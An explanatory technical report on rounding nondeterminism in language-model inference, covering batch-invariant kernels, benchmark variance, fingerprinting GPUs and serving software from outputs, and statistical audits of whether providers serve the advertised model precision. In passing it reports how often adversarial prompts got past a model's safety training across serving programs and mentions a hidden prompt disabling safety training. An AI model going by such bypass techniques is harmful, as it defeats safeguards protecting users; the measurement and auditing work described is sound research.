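In FP32, the typical change fell to between 0.00002 and 0.00004. By the same formula, one or two in every thousand texts of 1,000 tokens would diverge. The number of flips is proportional to the size of the rounding errors, so rounding errors a tenth the size cause a tenth as many flips, and only exact agreement eliminates them.

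### From one word to a different text

A language model uses each token it produces as input for the next. Once a rounding error changes one token, the two runs continue from different texts and rarely converge again.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, for 1,000 greedy completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", each 1,000 tokens long. It got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight account for at most eight of the 80 texts, so at least 72 came from the other 992, which diverged from one another later.

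The engineers then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, they used one kernel configuration for all shapes. For attention, they fixed the size of the pieces each sum is split into, instead of the number of pieces. A sum over 1,000 stored tokens is always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. In a standard kernel, the number of pieces depends on how many cores must be kept busy. With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. The GPU was still running many threads concurrently, so this is also strong evidence that concurrency was not the cause.

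Making output repeatable slows generation. Generating 1,000 sequences of about 100 tokens with a smaller model took 26 seconds with the default software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel. The batch-invariant matrix multiplication alone was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's. The slowdown seems to have shrunk since. *Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) measured only about 4% with a newer version of vLLM, though for one small model on one consumer GPU.

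Batch invariance does not make different GPU types agree, because each may still have its own kernels and its own tensor-core arithmetic.

### How far scores and answers spread

Yuan and colleagues measured how benchmark results change when only the hardware setup changes. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The five benchmarks were AIME'24 (30 problems from a mathematics competition), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), and three levels of programming tasks. Each model ran each benchmark in 12 configurations, combining two GPU types (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. Decoding was greedy, so in exact arithmetic each model would have produced the same results in all 12 configurations.

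The table gives the standard deviation over the 12 configurations. For length, it is the average of the standard deviations for the individual problems.

| Model and benchmark | Spread in | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning), AIME'24 | accuracy, points | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| | length, tokens | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning), MATH500 | accuracy, points | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
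| | length, tokens | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | accuracy, points | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| | length, tokens | 124 | 41 | 3 |

The nine-point spread on AIME'24, the paper's best-known figure, corresponds to fewer than three problems out of 30. A model with a 50% chance of getting each answer right would show almost the same standard deviation, 9.1 points. On MATH500, the spread for the same model is about one point. Rounding therefore makes scores very unreliable on small benchmarks but only slightly unreliable on larger ones. Answer lengths vary much more for the reasoning model because its long answers have more places where a flip can occur and more text that can change afterwards.

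FP16, which rounds more finely than BF16, usually reduced the spread. FP32 nearly removed it, but Yuan and colleagues report that FP32 doubles memory use and running time. They recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run. Otherwise, they suggest sampling several answers at random and reporting the average with error bars.

Measurements from 2026 show the same pattern on newer hardware. Cooper and colleagues compared A100, L40S and H100 GPUs on three models and four benchmarks. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of problems got different texts on at least one pair of GPUs. Greedy decoding ignores the random seed, but changing the seed on a single GPU still changed up to 25% of texts because it affected which requests shared a batch. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) kept the hardware fixed and switched between BF16 and FP16, which changed the output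 for 49% to 100% of prompts. Even a tiny change in batch size can alter the text. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), which used small models on one GPU, computing prompts in batches of four changed 69% of outputs that were only 128 tokens long.

Rounding can change the text even when a server handles one request at a time. Many servers use prefix caching, which stores the attention results for earlier prompts and reuses them when a new prompt begins with the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (Patodiya, 2026) tested prefix caching on 80 multi-step tasks in which a model calls software tools. With the cache off, repeated runs produced identical tokens and log-probabilities. Turning the cache on changed the course of 37.4% of the tasks for a 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights, and 82.5% with 4-bit weights.

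Quantization hardly raised the share of near-ties, but the cache changed the gap between the top two logits far more, by a median of 0.16 with 4-bit weights against 0.028 with 16-bit weights. Patodiya then converted the 4-bit weights back into 16-bit numbers and ran them on the 16-bit kernels. The weights had almost the same values as before, yet the share of changed tasks fell to 33.4%. The extra sensitivity therefore came mainly from the kernels for quantized weights, at least in the one serving program Patodiya tested with them.

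When Patodiya restored the cache to a known state before each run, the results with caching also repeated exactly. The server's output was determined by the request and the cache contents. But the cache contents depend on earlier requests, so a customer can't control them, just as they can't control the batch size.

### How often the final answer changes

The changed text is often just as good as the original. Both continuations about Feynman's birthplace were correct, because Queens is part of New York City. Yuan and colleagues point out that replacing "the" with "that" need not affect a grade.

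Rane measured this difference with a 4-billion-parameter model and 3,380 questions on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Sending the same requests in a different order changed 29% of the texts, but only 3.6% of the extracted answers and 1.7% of the grades. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested prefix caching on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Caching changed between 34% and 47% of the texts, depending on the model, while average accuracy moved by less than one point. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong, and roughly as many went from wrong to right. On the same benchmark, Patodiya found 20 changed grades in 1,300 comparisons. Thirteen were in favour of caching and seven against, a split compatible with chance.

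Individual answers can still change completely. In one of Rane's examples, the model solved a word problem correctly, with the answer 26, in all three runs without prefix caching. With caching on, the first 46% of the text was the same. The model then included one extra word in a restated sentence, and its calculation ended at 13. Accuracy over all the questions changed by only 0.02 points.

The reassuring figures come mostly from questions with short answers that a program can grade. They are weaker evidence about agents, because a flipped token can change a command and therefore everything the agent sees next. Patodiya's models solved too few of the multi-step tasks to show whether the changes helped or harmed performance.

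How much this variation matters depends on what one wants from the system. Joshi and colleagues distinguish between identical bits, a stable distribution of outputs, and a stable meaning. They argue that identical bits are the wrong goal for language models, since a single fixed answer hides how uncertain the model is. Thinking Machines Lab regards the variation as a bug to fix. For ordinary users, a stable meaning may well be enough. Identical bits are more useful for testing the layers below the model, because most of what happens there does not show up in grades. In Rane's reordering test, only about one in 17 changed texts received a different grade. Grades would also miss many faults for the same reason.

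### Background variation in a test

Harmless rounding can make a real change hard to detect. Rane also tested storing the attention results in FP8 instead of BF16, which changed 3.4% of grades, about twice as many as reordering the requests did. Compared with one reference run, this corrected 63 answers and spoiled 61, so accuracy barely changed. All nine modified configurations in the study, including this one, passed a test that allowed accuracy to change by at most one point. The loss of precision was deliberate here, but a fault that changed grades in the same way would also have passed.

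Comparing grades question by question is more sensitive than comparing averages, but the tester must know how many grades change when nothing is wrong. That number is uncertain. Rane restarted the unchanged system twice, and each pair of the three runs differed in 25 to 62 grades. A decision rule that used the two most similar runs as its baseline rejected the third, although all three had the same configuration. Rane therefore recommends at least three reference runs, including some with reordered requests.

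Batch-invariant kernels solve this problem more directly. With them, restarting the server, reordering the requests and turning on prefix caching changed none of the 3,380 texts, while the FP8 setting still changed 132 grades. By the rule of three, zero changes in 3,380 texts puts the rate of changed texts below about 0.09% with 95% confidence. Because these routine changes left every text the same, a single changed token is enough reason to investigate.

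However, the result applies only to the kernels that ran, not to the faster default kernels that a provider may use for its customers.

Because of rounding, a score also depends on the numerical configuration that produced it. Verma replaced one attention kernel with another, keeping the model, prompts and serving program the same, and between 39% and 55% of texts changed. When Verma reran one model without replacing the kernel, fewer than 1% of texts changed. Such consistent differences may make it possible to identify the configuration from the outputs.

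Switching to a different serving program can have a larger effect. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights on five serving programs and a reference implementation, using greedy decoding and one request at a time on one H100. The GSM8K score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B ranged from 61.9% to 78.5%. The share of adversarial prompts that got past the same model's safety training varied by 8.9 percentage points.

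Rounding is probably not the main reason for the 16.6-point range. Three of the five programs scored within 0.3 points of the reference, and Pape and colleagues trace part of the variation to default settings that users could correct. But small numerical differences can change the outcome of a close comparison. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3 4B scored 2.5 points higher than the DeepSeek model with the reference implementation, but half a point lower, or one question, with one of the other programs.

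A score is therefore hard to interpret without the GPU type, number format, serving program and version, attention kernel, batch policy and cache settings. Few papers report all of these. Pape and colleagues screened about 35,000 machine-learning papers and, according to Verma's summary, found 9,018 that ran language models locally. Of those that released no code, about 36% named the serving program.

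## Can outputs reveal which chip and software produced them?

Rounding differences are a nuisance in benchmarks, but they can be evidence of which chip and software produced an output. If one configuration always rounds the same way and others round differently, a tester can infer the configuration from the output. This is easiest when the tester can feed numbers directly into the arithmetic.

### Sums that expose the arithmetic

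A single calculation tells FP32 from FP64, the 64-bit format that Python uses:

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴

In FP64 the result is 1. FP32 has only 24 significant binary digits (23 stored bits and an implicit leading 1), so just above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, it can represent only even integers. The sum 16,777,217 rounds down to 2²⁴, and the result is 0. The detection premise is certain here, because a machine that rounds every step to FP32 cannot return 1. Smaller powers of two detect the shorter formats in the same way. The smallest power at which adding 1 has no effect is 2¹¹ in FP16 and 2⁸ in BF16.

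In 1983 the Berkeley professor William Kahan wrote Paranoia, a program that runs such probes on a machine whose arithmetic is unknown. Sumner and Gay (1986) translated it into C in *A C version of Kahan's Floating Point Test "Paranoia"*. The program first doubles a number W until adding 1 to it has no effect. It then adds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to W until the sum changes, and the size of the change is the base of the machine's arithmetic. On a machine with three decimal digits, W reaches 1024, which the machine stores as 1020. Adding 1, 2 or 4 changes nothing, but adding 8 gives 1028, which rounds to 1030. The change is 10, so the machine uses base 10.

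Finer tests reveal how a chip rounds. Paranoia adds to 1 exactly half the gap between 1 and the next larger number the chip can represent, then adds slightly more than half. Under the IEEE standard, the first sum rounds down to 1 and the second rounds up to the next number. A chip that cuts off extra digits returns 1 both times. A chip without a sticky bit, which records whether any non-zero digits lie beyond the ones the adder has kept, can also return 1 both times because it has no record of the difference between the two sums. Paranoia classes a missing sticky bit as a flaw, which is less serious than the failure it reports for an error such as 2 + 2 = 5.

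Paranoia's findings are specific to a combination of chip, number format and compiler. Kohl (1994), in *Paranoia says i386 floating point support is (mostly) excellent*, ran the program on an i386 computer. It reported possible double rounding of very small numbers (rounding first to a longer format and then again to the final one) in double precision but not in single precision. Paranoia also prints a list of what it does not test, such as powers and the accuracy of conversion between decimal and binary. Its best rating, that the arithmetic "appears to be Excellent", covers only the properties it tests.

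### Working out the order of addition

The order of addition is harder to find because there are so many possibilities. In FP16, the numbers 0.5, 512 and 512.5 add up to 1025 from left to right, but to 1024 if the machine adds 512 and 512.5 first. *Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents FPRev, a tool that uses such differences to reconstruct the whole order.

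FPRev fills the input with ones, then replaces one of them with a huge number M and another with −M. Any ones that the kernel adds to M or −M before these two cancel disappear in the rounding. The ones it adds afterwards survive, so the output is a count of them. With four numbers, this is enough to tell a kernel that adds them one at a time from a kernel that adds two pairs and then combines the results:

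| Input | One at a time | In pairs |
|---|---|---|
| M, −M, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| M, 1, −M, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| M, 1, 1, −M | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, M, −M | 0 | 2 |

There are more than 10¹⁶ orders in which to add 32 numbers, but the basic version of FPRev can identify the one a kernel uses with only 496 inputs, one for each pair of positions. The improved version usually needs fewer. Xie and colleagues prove that two different orders must give different outputs for at least one of the 496 inputs, so a finite black-box test can determine the order conclusively, which is unusual. The proof assumes that the order is fixed, so it does not cover kernels with atomic adds or kernels whose order depends on the values. The result also holds only for the input size tested, and it is no evidence that the chip multiplies correctly, since nearly all the numbers in the inputs are ones.

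FPRev found that the V100's tensor cores add four products to the running total in one step, the A100's eight, and the H100's sixteen. The order within a step makes no difference, because the chip lines up all the products with the largest one, cuts off the digits beyond a fixed width, and adds what remains. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) cites experiments that found this width to be 24 bits on the V100, 25 on the A100, and 26 on the H100. A tester with direct access can therefore tell these three chips apart by either the number of products added per step or the width.

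Some operations do not reveal which chip ran them. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, added up lists of single-precision numbers in the same order on all three GPUs. Other operations distinguish only some chips. When Xie and colleagues multiplied a matrix by a vector on three CPUs, an Intel Xeon E5-2690 and an AMD EPYC added the products in the same order, while an Intel Xeon Silver 4210 used a different one.

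Other researchers have used such probes to describe the arithmetic completely. In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) used inputs that make single-bit differences visible to write a software model of each tensor core. They then compared each model with the real chip on ten million random values and corrected it until the two agreed on every bit. If each value counts as one trial, the rule of three limits disagreements on such random inputs to about three in ten million, so rare exceptions could remain. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) addresses this with a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver constructs inputs that expose undocumented behaviour, so the tester does not have to find them by chance.

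### From single operations to a whole model

A customer of an AI service can send only prompts, so the numbers that reach a tensor core depend on the model. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2025) was among the first attempts to identify GPUs from the outputs of modern models.

One of their two methods constructs border inputs, which lie so close to the boundary between two answers that rounding determines which one the model gives. For image classifiers, they ran a picture on two configurations and adjusted its pixels step by step until the two gave different labels. A small model labelled one such picture a frog when computed in FP16 and a plane when computed in 8-bit integers. The tester then needs only the label to tell the two configurations apart. The method did not work well for language models, because tokens, unlike pixels, cannot be changed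 by small amounts, and because the search needs a lot of memory.

For language models, they used the logits instead. They asked a model for random words, a request that leaves many next tokens about equally probable, and recorded the 256 largest logits at each position. They split each logit into its sign, exponent and significand, and trained a classifier to recognise the configuration from the patterns. When the tester knows the weights, and can therefore run the same model on every candidate configuration beforehand, the results were good:

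| What the classifier had to identify | Candidates | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU, number format and attention kernel, for Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 83.9% | 5.6% |
| GPU, format, attention kernel and division of work among GPUs, through a serving program | 16 | 99.1% | 6.3% |
| Chip from NVIDIA, AMD or Amazon, and format | 6 | 96.4% | 16.7% |
| Number format only, for models absent from the training data | 4 | 22.7% to 60.3% | 25% |

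The 83.9% averages perfect accuracy on the nine BF16 configurations and about 68% accuracy on the nine FP16 ones. Perhaps BF16's coarser rounding makes configurations easier to tell apart.

In the last row, the tester did not have the weights. Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on some language models and tested it on others, and in the worst case it did no better than guessing. This is not surprising, because two models differ far more than two ways of rounding the same model. The task was also easier than the others, since the classifier had to identify only the number format, not the GPU. Even here, the tester received far more output probabilities per position than commercial services usually return.

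Even with the weights, a tester using border inputs could not distinguish between two older GPUs, the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti, or between different versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming software, on the same GPU. Changing the batch size, by contrast, altered the logits so much that the tester needed separate reference data for each common size.

### Identification from text alone

The main advance since then is a method that does not need logits. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) identify the serving program, the attention kernel and the GPU from the text of the answers, although they still need to know the model and its system prompt. They chose prompts that exercise different stages of the computation. Some require a yes or no answer, which tests how the system processes the prompt. Others require the model to recall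 a string of rare characters, find a number in a long text, or repeat a sentence 100 times.

One of the yes-or-no questions is whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. A 7-billion-parameter model gave "Yes" a probability of 38% on an A100, and 56% on an H100 with a different serving program and attention kernel. With greedy decoding, the first system answers "No" and the second "Yes". One such answer is weak evidence of which system produced it, but the pattern across a hundred answers is stronger evidence.

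Wimbauer and colleagues tested three small models on 30 configurations, which combined four serving programs, six attention kernels and three GPU types. The table gives the average accuracy over the three models.

| Component | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving program | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% | 25% |
| Attention kernel | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% | 17% |
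| GPU type | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% | 33% |

At temperature zero, 113 prompts were enough to identify the full configuration with a perfect score, and about ten were enough to identify the serving program alone. Wimbauer and colleagues explain that, without sampling noise, the classifier only has to match the answers to a configuration in its training set. The score therefore shows that the 30 configurations differ and that each repeats its answers, but not that the classifier could handle a configuration outside that set. Wimbauer and colleagues also submitted all prompts at a fixed position in the batch, which an ordinary customer cannot arrange, although they report that identification remains feasible in a range of realistic settings.

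At higher temperatures, the result is weak evidence on its own. Suppose a provider advertises H100s, and a customer thinks this claim is 90% likely to be true, with 5% each for the A100 and the L4, the other two GPUs in the study. At temperature 0.9, the method identifies the right GPU 58% of the time, and suppose its errors are evenly divided between the other two. If the result is the H100, the probability that the claim is true rises from 90% to 96%. If the result is a different GPU, the probability falls to 83%.

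### Which changes leave a trace

A tester who knows the exact configuration can skip the classifier and compare outputs bit for bit. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) investigates when this works. Cankaya used two common serving programs, unmodified and with no special settings for repeatability, mostly on prompts of about 10,000 tokens. When comparing generated text, Cankaya fed both systems the same tokens so that one changed word could not make the rest of the text diverge.

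Repeated runs gave bitwise identical log-probabilities if the following stayed the same:

- the GPU model
- the software versions, including the attention kernel
- the weights, with their quantization format and its kernel
- the way the model was divided among GPUs
- the batch size

The only exceptions were some models with integer-quantized weights. Cankaya traced these to a kernel that uses atomic adds. Switching to a different kernel for the same weights made the results repeatable.

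Cankaya then changed one condition at a time. Some changes that are obvious when the tester recomputes the answer on the same GPU model become invisible on a different model, because changing the GPU also causes a difference. The right-hand column gives the difference between an A100 and an H100 when a setting also changes, divided by the difference when only the GPU changes. A value near 1 means that the change of setting does not stand out.

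| Setting | Visible on the same GPU model? | Prompt processing / generation, across GPU models |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization method (two 4-bit methods) | yes | 26.7 / 21.0 |
| Attention method | yes | 10.5 / 5.0 |
| Batch size | usually | 1.08 / 1.03 |
| Tensor parallelism (splitting each multiplication among GPUs) | yes | 0.90 / not measured |
| Pipeline parallelism (giving each GPU different model layers) | no | |
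| Minor firmware differences | no | |

The two kinds of parallelism differ because tensor parallelism changes how the GPUs add up each sum, whereas pipeline parallelism only passes finished results from one GPU to the next. Only some software updates change the computed values. Moving from CUDA 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the A100, but moving from 11.8 to 12.1 changed the model's intermediate values by 1% to 5%.

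Outputs revealed the batch size only some of the time. For prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the results of prompt processing did not depend on it, apparently because the software uses the same kernels for all large inputs. During generation, neighbouring sizes such as four and five sometimes gave identical results. The content of the other requests in a batch never affected the results. If a provider uses batch-invariant kernels, outputs do not reveal the batch size at all.

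### Reproducing a GPU in software

Cankaya also wrote an emulator, a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts every bit a GPU would produce. It builds on descriptions of tensor cores by Khattak and Mikaitis and by Xie and colleagues. For the A100, it aligns the products in a 26-bit window, cuts off any bits that fall outside it, adds the rest as integers, and shortens the total to FP32.

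Besides the multiplications inside the tensor cores, the emulator must reproduce the GPU's special circuits for functions such as exponentials and square roots, whose results can differ from the correctly rounded value by up to two units in the last digit. Cankaya ran these circuits on every possible input and stored the results in tables. The emulator must also add partial sums in the same order as the software. Cankaya found no pattern in how NVIDIA's own library selects its kernels, and so catalogued its selections.

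The test model was Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. For its feedforward block, the emulator matched the A100, L40, L40S and H100 exactly when these ran kernels from an open NVIDIA library. For the attention block on an A100, none of 71 million intermediate values differed. A pass through all 36 blocks on an A100 also matched. With NVIDIA's standard library, the only remaining mismatch was on the H100, where the library used a proprietary kernel for one of the multiplications when the input was 100 tokens long, and 37.9% of the values in that multiplication differed. The differences disappeared for inputs of 250 tokens or more. The emulator does not yet cover AMD chips, training, or mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. Most of the largest current models are mixture-of-experts models.

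By the rule of three, if a tester recomputes 3,200 randomly chosen answers and all match exactly, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.1% of the answers came from a configuration that would have given different bits. Cankaya's estimates imply that the arithmetic for a sample of this size, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, would occupy about three server processors for a day, or at least thirty with emulation. The tester would also need the provider's records of the batch size at every step, which customers do not normally receive.

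### What a match leaves open

Two GPUs can produce bitwise identical outputs without being the same device. Cankaya compared A100s from two rental companies, in two physical formats, and found identical outputs. Outputs from the H100 and the newer H200 also matched, but those from the A100 and the A40, which belong to the same NVIDIA generation, did not. Manufacturing defects vary from chip to chip, but NVIDIA switches off defective cores and sells every chip of a given model with the same number of working cores. The circuits that add the results of multiplications are the same in all these chips.

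Outputs can identify a configuration, or a group of configurations that round alike, but not an individual device. Zhang and colleagues mention a customer who worries that a provider's GPUs are not in the agreed location. Identifying the GPU type would help only if the actual and agreed locations had different types, because an H100 in one country gives the same bits as an H100 in another. This uniformity helps with fault detection, since any healthy card of the same model can supply the reference run.

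A second limit is that the tester can identify only configurations on the list of candidates. A classifier trained on 30 configurations assigns every system to one of them, even if it belongs to none. Exact comparison avoids this error because an unlisted configuration will usually match nothing, but the tester still learns only that some part of the claimed configuration is wrong. Both methods require someone to run the same weights on the candidate systems or in an emulator. Wimbauer and colleagues consider this infeasible for the proprietary systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An auditor who received the weights from such a company would be better placed to do this than its customers.

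A third limit is that when the emulator matches an H100 bit for bit, no test of those bits can distinguish the GPU from the ordinary processor running the emulator. An exact match is strong evidence that the computation followed the H100's rounding rules with the stated weights and software, which is enough to support a claim about the numerics. To claim that a physical H100 did the work, an evaluator also needs a reason to believe that nobody would have bothered to emulate one.

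## Can benchmarks or text samples show that a model runs at the claimed precision?

Bit-for-bit comparison requires batch records from the provider, and most customers see only the text of the answers. Suppose such a customer pays for a model at 16-bit precision and suspects that the provider is serving a cheaper 8-bit or 4-bit version.

The claim that a provider uses the advertised precision is an identity claim, which is separate from the adequacy claim that the model works well enough. A model running at full precision can still work poorly if the serving software garbles the prompts.

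### Comparing two sets of answers

At temperatures above zero, even an honest provider's answers vary, so comparing single answers proves little. The customer can instead compare how often two systems give each possible answer. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) does this with a two-sample test, using one sample of answers from the provider and one from a reference copy of the model. The customer can run the reference copy if the weights are public. With a closed model, the customer can still compare today's answers with earlier ones to check whether the service has changed.

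The test works as follows:

1. The null hypothesis is that, for every prompt in the test, the provider's system and the reference give each answer with the same probability.
2. The auditor collects answers from both. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and an average of ten answers per prompt from each system.
3. A statistic measures how far apart the two samples are.
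4. To find out how large the statistic gets by chance, the auditor pools the answers, shuffles them into two new groups, and recalculates it, many times over. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original one.
5. If the p-value is below a chosen level, such as 5%, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis. An honest provider then has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

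The statistic that worked best, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is based on the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. It is the average number for two reference answers, plus the average for two of the provider's answers, minus twice the average for one of each. In the recipe example, suppose the reference writes "eggs" 50% of the time and "butter" 50%, while the provider's system writes "eggs" 60% of the time and "butter" 40%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.50, two provider answers with probability 0.52, and one of each with probability 0.50. The statistic is 0.50 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02. It would be zero if both systems wrote "eggs" at the same rate.

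This statistic compares one position at a time, so it misses some differences. Suppose one model writes "salted butter" or "brown sugar", and the other writes "salted sugar" or "brown butter", each half the time. The statistic is zero, although the two models never give the same answer.

A test's power is the probability that it detects a given change. In simulations, Gao and colleagues found a median power of 77.4% against a set of changes that included 4-bit and 8-bit quantization and watermarking, which hides a statistical mark in the text. The power was much lower when the only change was from FP32 to FP16. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 10% chance that the provider has altered the model, and runs a test with 77.4% power and a 5% false alarm rate. That chance rises to 63% if the test flags a change and falls to 2.6% if it doesn't.

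In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, counting either FP32 or FP16 as honest. They flagged 11, where a false-alarm rate of at most 1% would lead us to expect fewer than one by chance. The outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the outputs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

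The outcome depended on the prompts. Fireworks' version of Llama 3.1 8B passed with the Wikipedia prompts but failed with programming and chat prompts. Together.ai, which Liang co-founded, passed every test, although it had disclosed that it used quantization. If it had quantized the models that Gao and colleagues tested, the tests did not detect this.

### How small a change a text sample can reveal

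Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, had less success with the same statistic. Its power against 8-bit versions of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the rate of false alarms. Its power was higher with larger models, but fell to about 5% when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version. The median that Gao and colleagues reported also covers changes that are easier to detect, such as 4-bit quantization. If we think there is a 10% chance that a provider is using the 8-bit version, passing a test with 20% power and a 5% false alarm rate lowers that chance only to 8.6%.

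A newer method uses paid queries more efficiently. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt once to the provider and 100 times to a local reference copy of the model. They rank the possible tokens at each position from most to least probable under the reference model, starting at 1, and score each answer by the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. Less probable tokens therefore give a higher score.

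The auditor then records how the provider's answer ranks among the 100 reference answers, as a fraction between 0 and 1, breaking ties at random. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so over 100 prompts about ten fractions should fall between 0 and 0.1, about ten between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the fractions depart from an even spread. The prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT, so a provider would have trouble telling them from ordinary traffic.

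Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that send anything from none to all of their requests to a quantized model, and averaged the test's power over these shares. A test that can't detect quantization would still raise false alarms 5% of the time, so its average power would be about 0.05.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
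| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |

The rank-based test is clearly better at detecting the 4-bit Gemma model. For the 8-bit Gemma model, its score is what one would expect if quantization had changed nothing. The test can detect other changes, since it scored between 0.86 and 0.90 when a hidden prompt switched off a model's safety training. But 8-bit quantization has very little effect on these short answers (at most 30 tokens).

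More queries help, but the number needed can grow quickly. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) analyses gateways that divert only some requests to another model. If the substitute's answers stand out clearly, the number of queries an auditor needs is inversely proportional to the share of requests diverted. Otherwise, it is inversely proportional to the square of that share, so if a provider diverts a tenth as many requests, the auditor needs a hundred times as many queries.

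A rejection also doesn't show what caused it. When Zhu and colleagues audited live services, the MMD test rejected Hugging Face's version of Mistral 7B every time, while the rank-based test rejected it only 19% of the time. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

Differences in hardware did not cause this problem. When the reference ran on an A6000 GPU, both tests mostly accepted the same models running on an A100, even though switching GPUs often changes the text under greedy decoding. Serving software may still matter. Comparing a provider with a single reference would treat ordinary deployment choices as fraud, so *API-TAIL* (2026) defines an honest provider as one whose answers fit at least one configuration on a list of legitimate ones. However, a longer list can let more alterations pass as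 honest.

All these audits rely on the provider treating test queries like any others. A provider that recognises test queries can answer them with the genuine model and use the substitute for all other queries.

### Why benchmark scores separate precisions poorly

A customer could also run a public benchmark and compare the score with the published one. Cai and colleagues tested how well this exposes a switch to FP8. The table gives the average scores at temperature 0.5, in per cent, for the full-precision model and then for the FP8 version.

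| Model | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (harder mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 / 62.3 | 65.4 / 61.6 | 20.4 / 15.2 | 22.6 / 20.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.2 / 77.8 | 88.4 / 87.5 | 35.6 / 35.6 | 29.6 / 33.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.9 / 71.9 | 81.8 / 79.5 | 33.3 / 32.6 | 28.8 / 27.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 82.2 / 82.0 | 86.8 / 86.9 | 37.4 / 37.7 | 30.1 / 31.1 |
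| Mistral 7B | 59.1 / 58.7 | 36.0 / 32.3 | 9.0 / 7.6 | 21.6 / 22.7 |

After quantization, no model's MMLU score changed by more than half a point. Mistral's score on GSM8K fell by 3.7 points, but the full-precision model's scores had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs. The larger Llama model gained 3.7 points on GPQA, so the changes don't have a consistent direction.

The smaller Llama model's 5.2-point drop on MATH is the most likely to reflect real damage from quantization. But the quantized model got exactly the same score in all four runs, which would be very unlikely at temperature 0.5 unless the runs shared a random seed. The four runs may therefore provide no more evidence than a single run.

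A small drop would be hard to interpret anyway, because the auditor must know what an honest provider would have scored under the same conditions. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider who doesn't disclose the sampling temperature can blame a low score on it. The score also depends on the grading program. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting the final answer, and one model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

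Trained classifiers did no better. Cai and colleagues trained four types of classifier on 10,000 answers from each version of a model, and none could distinguish 8-bit from full-precision answers much better than chance. Earlier researchers had used the same approach to tell different models' answers apart with about 98% accuracy. Log-probabilities are much more sensitive to quantization, but many services don't return them.

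### Testing whether the model works well enough

Benchmarks are better suited to judging adequacy, because adequacy is about tasks. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight Kimi models, has released tests for companies that serve them. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, users had reported strange benchmark scores for Kimi models, many of them caused by wrong decoding settings, such as the temperature. The company then found subtler differences between its own service and those of other providers, and further tests showed that these differences were widespread.

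The Kimi Vendor Verifier consists of six checks:

- a preliminary check that the service enforces the required settings, which it must pass before the rest begins
- OCRBench, a five-minute test of reading text in images
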